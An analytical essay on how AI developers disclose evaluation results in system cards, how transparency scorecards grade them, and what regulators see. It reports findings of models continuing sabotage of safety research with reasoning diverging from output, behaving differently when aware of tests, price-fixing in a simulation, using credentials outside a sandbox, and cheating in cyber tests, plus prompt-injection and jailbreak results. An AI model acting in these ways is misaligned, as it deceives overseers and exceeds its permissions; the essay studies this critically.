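OpenAI was more open about two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew its support for both in 2026 and publicly explained why. Outsiders can check such an explanation for SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark's material is public. Each problem is a real bug report from a Python project on GitHub, with the programmers' own fix and automatic tests that a model's fix has to pass. Anyone who doubts that a problem is faulty can write a correct fix and see whether it fails the tests. To look for contamination, they can check whether a model reproduces the original fix without seeing the code.

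Other developers can also disagree. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card covers both benchmarks and discusses possible contamination of the SWE-bench results separately. The public could not examine the bioweapons questions that disappeared from Anthropic's list in the same way, because Anthropic kept them private. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, wrote those questions, and outside experts graded the answers.

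Faults in a coding benchmark can affect safety judgments too. Anthropic used 42 of the harder SWE-bench Verified problems to assess whether its models could do long software tasks on their own, and set the threshold at solving half of them. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6. If the tests for ten of the 42 problems rejected every correct fix, the published score would make a model look safer than it was, because the model would have to solve more than 21 of the other 32, or about two-thirds, to cross the threshold.

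### Which earlier model to compare with

Even when a test stays the same, the choice of comparison model can change how the result looks. Mowshowitz objected that Google switched between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison model for Argon. He considered sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, the clearest case. In his summary of the report, Argon also beats 3.1 Pro at avoiding forbidden content and 3.8 Flash at resisting prompt injection.

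Switching models doesn't prove that Google picked the flattering comparison. Google may not have run the older 3.1 Pro on some of the newer tests, for instance. It could settle the matter by publishing both models' scores on every measure or explaining each gap.

Choosing which earlier model to compare against can greatly distort the results. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as each of two earlier ones, and their scores differ only by chance. It would beat either one half the time. If the developer compares it with whichever earlier model scored lower on each measure, it would win two-thirds of the time. With five earlier models to choose from, it would win five-sixths of the time.

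Anthropic's sandbox test shows how different an accurate comparison can look. Help Net Security reported results for five models, which used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in the following shares of scenarios:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate was 85% lower for Mythos 5.2 than for its immediate predecessor, Mythos 5.1, but barely different from the rate for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Readers can choose which comparison to use because they have all five figures.

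The choice of test can affect a result as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's headline cybersecurity result for Mythos 5.2 was that it found 10.2% more known flaws than Opus 5.5 and 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1. But Mediasat noticed a footnote in which Anthropic said that, on its other evaluations, Mythos 5.2's ability to find flaws was roughly on par with Opus 5.5's. A reader who saw only the headline would think the new model had a clear lead.

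A regulator needs results from the previous model of the same kind to find out whether behavior has got worse, and human scores or a fixed threshold to judge whether a model is dangerous. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model was more capable than Opus 5 at covert influence campaigns and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. It also disclosed that, in one set of tests, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models it compared.

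To judge how much risk a release adds, the regulator needs to know what people could already use. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model, Mythos Preview. *Claude Opus 4.8* accepts that reasoning for biological risk but regrets that tests were skipped. However, Mythos Preview was open only to selected partners, while Opus 4.8 was for general use, so for most potential attackers the relevant comparison was with the strongest Claude model already on general release.

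## How unfavourable and unresolved findings are presented

A developer that publishes a bad result still decides where in the document to put it. Few people will read the whole of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and many will stop after the executive summary. Readers can test such a summary by listing the results in the body that count against the model and checking which of them appear in the summary and the conclusion.

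### Summary against body in the June card

The June card has no overall conclusion, so its executive summary also has to serve as one. The table shows the results of the test for nine findings that Anthropic reports in the body of the card.

| Finding in the body | In the executive summary |
|---|---|
| Worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm | Yes, with a note that new instructions in the Claude app largely dealt with the problem |
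| Much less certainty than before that the model falls short of CB-2 | Yes |
| More destructive actions in coding tests than Opus 4.8 | In part: the model "sometimes" acts recklessly, with no comparison |
| A "significant chance" that a determined, well-resourced state could get the model without safeguards | No |
| METR's inability to put an upper limit on the model's AI research ability | No, only that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion |
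| A departure from the earlier trend in capabilities | No, the model is on the "expected trendline" |
| Weaker protection against attacks hidden in web pages | No |
| A greater tendency to continue sabotaging safety research once started | No |
| Price-fixing in a simulated business | No |

Anthropic's two-page summary does include other unfavourable findings, such as reasoning that is harder to read and significant rates of evaluation awareness. Some of these omissions would change a regulator's view of the model, although any summary this short of such a long document has to leave things out.

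The entry on capabilities is the most surprising because the summary leaves out a jump described in the body. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In the body, it reports that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both depart from the line fitted to earlier models, but in the summary and at the end of the section on AI research, it places Mythos 5 on the trend. These statements are compatible if the "expected" trend already includes the jump made by Mythos Preview.

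The summary is also selective about prompt injection. Anthropic cites its tests of coding and of operating a computer through the screen, where Mythos 5 ranks between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and an outside benchmark on which Mythos 5 had the best result yet. The summary omits the browser test, in which 6.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 with the safeguards then in use, compared with 2.0% against Mythos Preview and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. In the body of the report, Anthropic nevertheless calls Fable 5, which is the same underlying model, its most robust generally available model.

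Anthropic responded to the browser result by developing new safeguards, and no attack got past them in any of the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed. The company planned to deploy these safeguards across its products, so the problem may have been short-lived. The summary doesn't mention the browser result or the new safeguards.

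### What Simula's researchers found

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, took a harsher view of the card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights findings from a longer report, listed in *CAISS reports* as *A Detailed Analysis*. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documents and did not test the models. Testing would have been difficult anyway, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide in response to a US export-control order.

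Outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods. Others depend on very large computing budgets or on settings that Anthropic's public interface doesn't offer. Fable 5's classifiers also made it harder for outsiders to test the model.

The same difficulty affects safety judgments. Anthropic argued that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress, relying on its version of the capabilities index and on measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research. The index uses internal benchmark results, and Anthropic withholds some of the measures, citing competition, so outsiders can follow the argument but can't redo the calculation.

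Simula also criticizes Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, though the summary of the analysis doesn't specify which details. The cards' tables of contents give this criticism some support. Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview had a separate section on contamination, but no heading in the June card mentions it. The June card may still discuss it under another heading.

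Another complaint concerns a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without notice to the user. Anthropic added it to avoid helping other companies develop frontier models. Anthropic described the safeguard in the first version of the card, but a user or outside tester could still have received weaker answers without knowing why. On 11 June, two days after release, Anthropic replaced it with a visible safeguard that works like Fable 5's other classifiers.

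The current card describes the visible safeguard in place of the covert one, although the changelog and a section on model welfare still refer to the original. Simula's researchers do not mention this change in their summary.

Simula gives Anthropic credit on two points. Anthropic's card has more information about contamination, and about how its models compare with competitors', than the OpenAI and Google cards in the analysis. The researchers found reproducibility problems across the industry, and regressions in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation comparable to those in Anthropic's card.

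### A sevenfold increase, under one condition

Simula's most serious charge is that Anthropic reports safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It cites regressions on sabotage of safety research, prompt injection and self-harm. The charge is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic acknowledges that regression in the executive summary. It is fairer on prompt injection, though Mythos 5 resisted attacks in coding far better than Opus 4.8.

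Simula reports that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The figure comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, whose conclusions Anthropic printed in the card. The institute used each model as a research assistant on AI safety projects. In one version of the test, the institute wrote the start of the transcript so that the model appeared to have already begun undermining the research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

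Simula's sevenfold figure is correct for the comparison with Mythos Preview, and the increase over the Opus models is 14-fold. But Simula leaves out that the figure is for continuing sabotage that someone else began. Including that condition would have made the claim accurate and much less alarming. When the institute let Mythos 5 start from scratch, the model never compromised the research. It also partially refused to help with safety research in only 7.2% of cases, about half the rate of the other models.

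The institute still called the increase noteworthy because a model could drift into bad behavior in real use and then persist, or one misbehaving copy could draw others in. In 69% of the cases where Mythos 5 continued the bad behavior and the prepared transcript included reasoning, the model's reasoning diverged from its visible output, which the institute treats as covert behavior. Anthropic judged that the result was not "actively dangerous" because the testers had written the opening and earlier models had given similar results.

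A reader's impression of this finding depends on which parts of the published material they read. The institute's statement includes the rates and the reasons for concern. In the key findings at the start of the alignment section, Anthropic mentions the tendency without the rates and adds its own reassurance. The executive summary omits the finding. In its launch post, Anthropic describes the model's misaligned behavior as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

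One sentence in the summary would have been enough: "When testers had already started the sabotage, Mythos 5 continued it in 14% of cases, up from 2% for Mythos Preview, but it never started sabotage itself."

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked whether a near-final draft of the alignment section misrepresented or excluded anything important. The model's review described the section as a fair account. It also noted that staff had expected some of the regressions to result from decisions made to improve other things, and that the section doesn't explain those decisions. Anthropic published the review and commented that its tone was slightly warmer than the evidence merited.

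A developer's own model is hardly an independent auditor, but Anthropic's had access to internal discussions that no outsider could see. Anthropic asked it to compare the section with those discussions. A similar comparison between the executive summary and the body would be much easier, and outsiders could repeat it.

### Evaluation awareness as an open question

In one of Anthropic's tests, a pharmacy system was about to dispense warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. Mythos 5 called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" in its reasoning and considered what the "correct" behavior would be. It decided to raise the alarm without intervening. That may be the right response, but a model that chose it to pass a test might respond differently in a real pharmacy.

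Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in three ways. It looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with being tested, used a tool to translate that activity into words, and asked the model afterward how likely it was that the conversation had been artificial. All three methods found high rates. Awareness was lowest in scenarios based on real coding sessions, but two of the methods still found clearly more of it there than in actual use. The methods agreed only weakly with one another, and Anthropic doesn't know whether they detect different kinds of awareness or are unreliable.

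Counting how often a model mentions being tested can greatly understate its ability to recognise tests. Mythos 5 never mentioned being tested in the UK institute's test of unprompted sabotage. But when the institute gave it pairs of transcripts, one real and one an artificial copy, it identified the real one 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing.

To find out whether awareness of being tested affects the model's behavior, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with that awareness in 200 scenarios. One of the three versions it tried clearly worked. With it, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorization it couldn't verify and in bypassing approval steps, while help with weapons stayed rare.

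The experiment is hard to interpret. As controls, Anthropic also suppressed irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, and some of these controls raised misbehavior by a comparable amount. Part of the effect may therefore come from suppressing any pattern, whether or not it relates to awareness. The suppression of awareness may also have been incomplete, in which case the experiment would underestimate how much awareness improves behavior.

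A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its results look worse. Andon Labs, an outside tester, ran Fable 5 in a simulated vending-machine business against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing, even though it described this as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Andon Labs reported that the model often excused its conduct on the grounds that no real person could be harmed. A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behavior is always worse than tested behavior.

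Anthropic discounts its alignment results very little for the model's awareness of being tested. It considers this awareness unlikely to have significantly undermined its overall conclusions, and it remains fairly confident that it can detect major problems. Its stated reasons include the realistic coding scenarios, the limited effect of suppressing the awareness, and the record of earlier models, which behaved in use broadly as tests had predicted. The UK institute is more cautious about its own test, writing that it can't be confident that good performance represents how the model would behave in deployment.

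Neither organization offers an adjusted score. Anthropic could give a range, since it publishes misbehavior scores with and without suppression, but its headline comparison uses ordinary runs. OpenAI handles a similar uncertainty better in biology, where it shows Astra's score with refusals counted both ways. Anthropic could likewise show both alignment scores side by side, with the controls, so readers can judge how much the conclusion depends on the model not noticing the test.

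In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic still rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, but less than two months later it raised the rating for Fable 5.1.

### Findings left for a later report

Developers sometimes publish a result they can't yet explain. That is better than waiting for an explanation, but readers need to be able to find out what happened next. Anthropic's June card gives a good example. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a bug had affected all its past results on one AI research test, in which the model under test tries to make a small language model train faster. Scores depended partly on which processor a run was assigned. Anthropic held the processor constant, retested ten models and published the old and new scores together.

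On the corrected test, Opus 4.7's speed-up rose from 34.8-fold to 50.7-fold. Opus 4's rose from 2.99-fold to 3.95-fold, just below the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of human work. Anthropic also disclosed that it had printed the wrong figure in the Sonnet 4.6 card. Readers can see how the correction changed the results, and that the original test had understated what most of these models could do.

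A finding in the Claude Opus 4.6 card is less settled. Anthropic described one of the card's sabotage tests as under-elicited. For the June card, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could evade monitoring when given optimized prompts or extra training on successful attempts. Its performance rose nearly to the level Mythos Preview reached without such help. This suggests that elicitation can matter in sabotage tests, but it doesn't show how much better Opus 4.6 would have done. To find out, Anthropic would have to give Opus 4.6 the same help.

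OpenAI said it would investigate regressions in GPT-5.5. Simula notes comparable regressions in GPT-5.5's documentation but doesn't report the outcome of any investigation. A better score from GPT-5.6 wouldn't show that anyone had found out why GPT-5.5 got worse. Readers could follow open findings if developers kept a short list of them in each system card and carried each finding forward until they explained or dropped it.

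### The cost of disclosure

Much of the evidence Simula used against Anthropic came from Anthropic itself. Simula's researchers could quote the sabotage result only because Anthropic had published the UK institute's conclusions, including the institute's reasons for concern. A competitor that received the same result and left it out would look safer in a comparison of system cards. The number of regressions reported in a card therefore depends on how much the developer discloses as well as how its model behaves.

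This gives developers a reason to disclose less, and critics strengthen that reason when they leave out the conditions attached to a result. Simula's sevenfold claim will reach more people than the institute's account of prepared transcripts. There is no good evidence that such criticism led Anthropic to withhold anything, but the concern is realistic, since one of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees described silence on touchy subjects.

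Anthropic's openness in the body of its card doesn't excuse the gaps in the summary. A regulator can credit the openness and still object to the gaps, as Simula largely does. It could also require every developer to begin its card with a table of each safety measure on which the new model did worse than its predecessor, with the size of the change, the test conditions and a page reference. That would probably add a page or two to the June card. Critics could then quote regressions from every developer that had them, not just the most candid one.

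## Scorecards that grade developers on transparency

Simula's researchers compared a handful of system cards closely, which few readers have time to do. Scorecards condense this kind of work into a grade for each company. Their makers choose a list of indicators, collect evidence on each, have graders judge it, then weight and combine the judgments. Any of these steps can change the grade, so a regulator needs to know how the makers carried them out before relying on it.

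The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology.

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Staff then put the evidence in grading sheets, with a column for each company, and gave the sheets to seven outside experts in AI research and governance.

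The experts graded only the domains they knew well. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
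|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

Letter grades can make small differences look important. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02. If one expert had given it a B instead of a C in a single domain, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024, enough for a C+, even if all seven experts graded that domain. The institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the table and a C+ in the accompanying text.

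How well a company describes its tests counts toward its risk assessment grade, not its "information sharing" grade. Risk assessment makes up a sixth of the overall grade. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it has joined various voluntary schemes, and how it responds to proposed safety laws. A company can also gain credit for answering the institute's own survey, or for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

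### The evidence on testing

Three of the six risk-assessment indicators cover a company's own dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, and trials with human participants. The other three cover independent review of its evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find ways around its safeguards.

For dangerous-capability evaluations, the sheet has a row for each of five risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misaligned behavior, and manipulation. Staff summarized each company's verdict, reasons, tests and methods. This layout makes gaps easy to see. The sheet lists no AI research tests for xAI, no manipulation tests for OpenAI or Meta, and no dangerous-capability evaluations at all for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

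The elicitation indicator measures how clearly a company explains its methods for eliciting its models' capabilities. Staff noted that OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts, and that Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts on a similar test. For xAI, they found only that the company had tested model versions without safeguards. These entries help readers check which methods a company disclosed, but they can't establish that the company tried hard enough to elicit those capabilities.

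For independent review, staff looked for outside experts whom a company had hired to check its evaluations and how it interpreted the results. The entry is "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. A regulator who only compared companies with one another would miss this gap, because they all share it. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2028, but those auditors will have the narrower task of checking whether a developer has met its obligations under its safety framework.

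The survey produced some of the most useful evidence on external testing. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no external tests before release, so readers know its reports didn't omit any. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer, so readers can't tell whether they commissioned no tests or left them unreported.

Other entries are less informative. The longest continuous access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, which doesn't show how long evaluators typically had. SecureBio later had only four business days with Astra.

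The evidence also depends on which model the staff picked. They listed no human trials for Claude Opus 4.7 but noted that Anthropic had run two for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. xAI's column describes Grok 4.1, from November 2025, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 in April. All the grades predate the long June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as well as OpenAI's card for Astra.

Condensing so many documents also led to mistakes. The sheet describes Anthropic's result on a hacking benchmark as success within ten attempts in one line and as success on a single attempt in the next. According to the main text, only OpenAI disclosed whether outside testing came before or after broad internal use, but the sheet also has an answer for Meta.

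The grading scale may mix up the quality of testing with the safety of the model. To get an A in risk assessment, a company needs comprehensive tests, independent review and "no serious harm potential". An expert who took that last phrase to describe the model would have to mark down a company whose thorough tests revealed a dangerous capability.

### Grading promises and disclosures

Two other projects took narrower approaches. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work or worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

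One group of criteria covers the transparency of evaluation results. Anthropic scored highest, at 77%, because it had committed to publishing summaries of its evaluations and to notifying the US government if a model needed stronger protections. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform authorities in some circumstances but did not commit to publishing results. All 12 companies scored zero on the criterion for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

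The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. They excluded system cards because a card may describe something a company did only once, and because companies differ greatly in how much they publish.

The drawback of grading commitments is that a company can score high on a promise it doesn't keep, or score low even though it publishes information it never promised. xAI scored 75% for committing to publish information about risks, even though it had promised to share evaluation results and then launched Grok 4 without a card. Google DeepMind scored 25% on the same criterion, but Google later published a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon.

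The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in 2023, grades developers on what they disclose rather than what they promise. Each indicator is worth one point or none. The center's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's disclosure on each indicator and the scorers' reason for awarding or withholding the point.

Anthropic earned three of the 18 points for training data. It described how it acquires data, how website owners can opt out of its web crawler, and how it informs users that it may train on their conversations. For 11 of the other 15 indicators, it answered that some or all of the information was proprietary.

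The scoring is strict. Anthropic wrote that it had used several methods to clean its data, "including deduplication and classification", but received no point because the list might be incomplete. It also received no point for its disclosures about the people who produce training data, because it described their protections but not their pay. As with audit cards, the index gives credit for disclosure even when the answer is unflattering, so a company could have earned that point by admitting that it didn't know these people's working conditions.

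Disclosures about training data can also help readers check for contamination. The Stanford scorers' example of a full answer on data processing includes a step that removes overlap between training and test data.

### Why the scorecards disagree

The table compares five companies on the two scorecards that cover them all. The last column is the criterion on publishing information about risks.

| Company | Future of Life Institute: risk assessment | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Stelling and colleagues: commitment to publish |
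|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | 75% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 33% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 20% | 25% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | 50% |
| xAI | D- | D | 16% | 75% |

Both scorecards place Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the projects share material. The Future of Life Institute had its own experts grade safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The institute also took a list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of AI companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks, last updated in September 2025.

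The scorecards disagree most clearly over Google DeepMind and Meta. AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind well ahead. But Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modeling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also count factors such as safety research and model cards.

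Meta's lead over Google DeepMind also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Stelling and colleagues weight four dimensions equally, and Google DeepMind is ahead in only one of them, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If that dimension counted for 40% of the total and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by about 21.8% to 21.0%. A regulator who cares most about safeguards could reasonably use those weights and rank Google DeepMind above Meta.

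Other differences come from timing. The 34% and the B- apply to different versions of Anthropic's framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with one that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, a change the Future of Life Institute's experts criticized.

The scorecards also differ in how they treat developers that have not published a framework. Stelling and colleagues left out Mistral and Zhipu, the maker of Z.ai, because neither had published the framework it promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. Cohere, which had published one, came last with 8%. The Future of Life Institute included Mistral and gave it an F.

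### Objections to the grades

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It uses outside benchmark results in its domain on current harms, but those measure general safety, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It also admits that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice. Stelling and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

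A low grade is easier to interpret than a middling one. An F in risk assessment mostly means that there was little or nothing to assess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, but reviewers praised OpenAI for covering the most risks and Anthropic for its tests of autonomous research and scheming, and judged Google DeepMind's model cards less detailed. A regulator who saw only the grades would miss these differences.

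Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A company with the median score could therefore close much of its shortfall by making commitments that at least one competitor has already made. This is their answer to companies that might also object that the standards are unrealistic, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop theirs. But the calculation can't show that competitors keep those commitments, or that the same commitments would work equally well at other companies.

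For Chinese companies, a scorecard that rewards voluntary publication may partly measure differences between legal systems. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts summaries of Chinese law to help them account for this.

A similar argument concerns developers of open models, such as Mistral. Anyone who downloads an open model can write new instructions for it or train away its safeguards, so indicators on published instructions and protection against such training suit these developers less well. But this doesn't explain the blank entries for Mistral's dangerous-capability evaluations. Open-model developers can also test before release, and they have more reason to because they can't recall a model afterward.

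### Whether scorecards change what companies publish

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Stelling and colleagues also expect public assessment to encourage improvement, but they support this mainly with general research on corporate reputation. One of their citations, presumably a mistake, is to a 1997 study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents.

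The record since then is mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest index, and the institute credits it with a more detailed framework and more testing. But the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the grades may have contributed little to the improvement. xAI did not answer the survey for the first time since the first edition.

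Two companies weakened their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of the three internal bodies that oversaw its framework. Both companies' scores fell on the affected criteria, but the prospect of a lower score evidently didn't prevent the changes.

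The best evidence that a scorecard can produce new information is that Z.ai disclosed its lack of outside testing in response to the survey. The survey answers appear in the scorecard's appendix, where people who read only the companies' own reports won't find them, and four of the nine companies gave no answers. A regulator with legal powers could put the same questions to all nine and require them to publish the answers in their evaluation reports.

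## What governments and hired evaluators see that the public does not

Some outsiders already get evaluation details that companies never publish. The table shows the usual arrangement for each group, though terms vary by company and country.

| Reader | What they see | Terms | What may become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The system card and any risk report | The developer decides, above a minimum that some laws set | All of it |
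| Outside evaluator | The model before release, sometimes without safeguards or with its reasoning visible | An agreement with the developer | A summary in the card, and sometimes the evaluator's own report |
| Government tester | Much the same, for models from several developers | Usually a voluntary agreement | Selected findings, sometimes weeks after release |
| Regulator | Reports that the law requires and, in the EU, further documents on request | Legal duties with penalties | A summary or a redacted copy |

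### What developers must tell officials

The European Commission is entitled to the most detailed account. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could harm the public on a large scale. Most major developers have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market.

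The Model Report must include much of what Reed and colleagues found missing from public reports in 2025. The developer must describe how it ran and scored its evaluations, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and what access and resources its own testers and outside evaluators had. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Finally, it must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An official who read both developers' reports could probably tell that Developer A tested for three weeks and Developer B for one day.

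The public is entitled to much less. Under the code, a developer publishes only a summary of the Model Report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it need not include the samples or the account of elicitation.

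Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has also hired a consortium that includes SecureBio to supply ready-made and custom biological evaluations over three years. The Commission could therefore check a claim in a Model Report against the model. But officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public may learn little about the results.

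American state laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies in full to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. The law doesn't require them to report the number of attempts, the tools or a measure of uncertainty, so a developer could probably comply with a summary much less detailed than STREAM calls for.

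Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. From these summaries, officials can learn something about a model that a company is using but hasn't yet released or described in a system card. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

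SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A marked redaction is much better than an unmarked omission because a regulator can ask about it. But the rule only helps with information that the developer would otherwise have published, so a developer that writes a two-sentence summary of its biology tests has no redactions to explain.

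New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach to publication. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Those audits cover a developer's obligations under its own safety framework, so a company could pass by running every test it promised, even if the tests were weak.

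### How government testers work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. It depends on the developers' cooperation and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. In 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

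A government tester can compare models across companies in a way that no single developer's card can. In its cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its reasoning. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from two years of testing. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Protection varied across companies, but a customer would need the companies' names to use this finding.

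AISI's reports on its own tests can disclose more than most system cards. In December 2026 it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted entry point. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used about 73 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, it took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

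AISI gave many reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and one standard Windows protection was off. A misconfigured router had also given the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI also noted that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. Readers therefore know the version, the safeguards, the time, the budget and the main faults of the set-up, which covers much of what separated Developers A and B.

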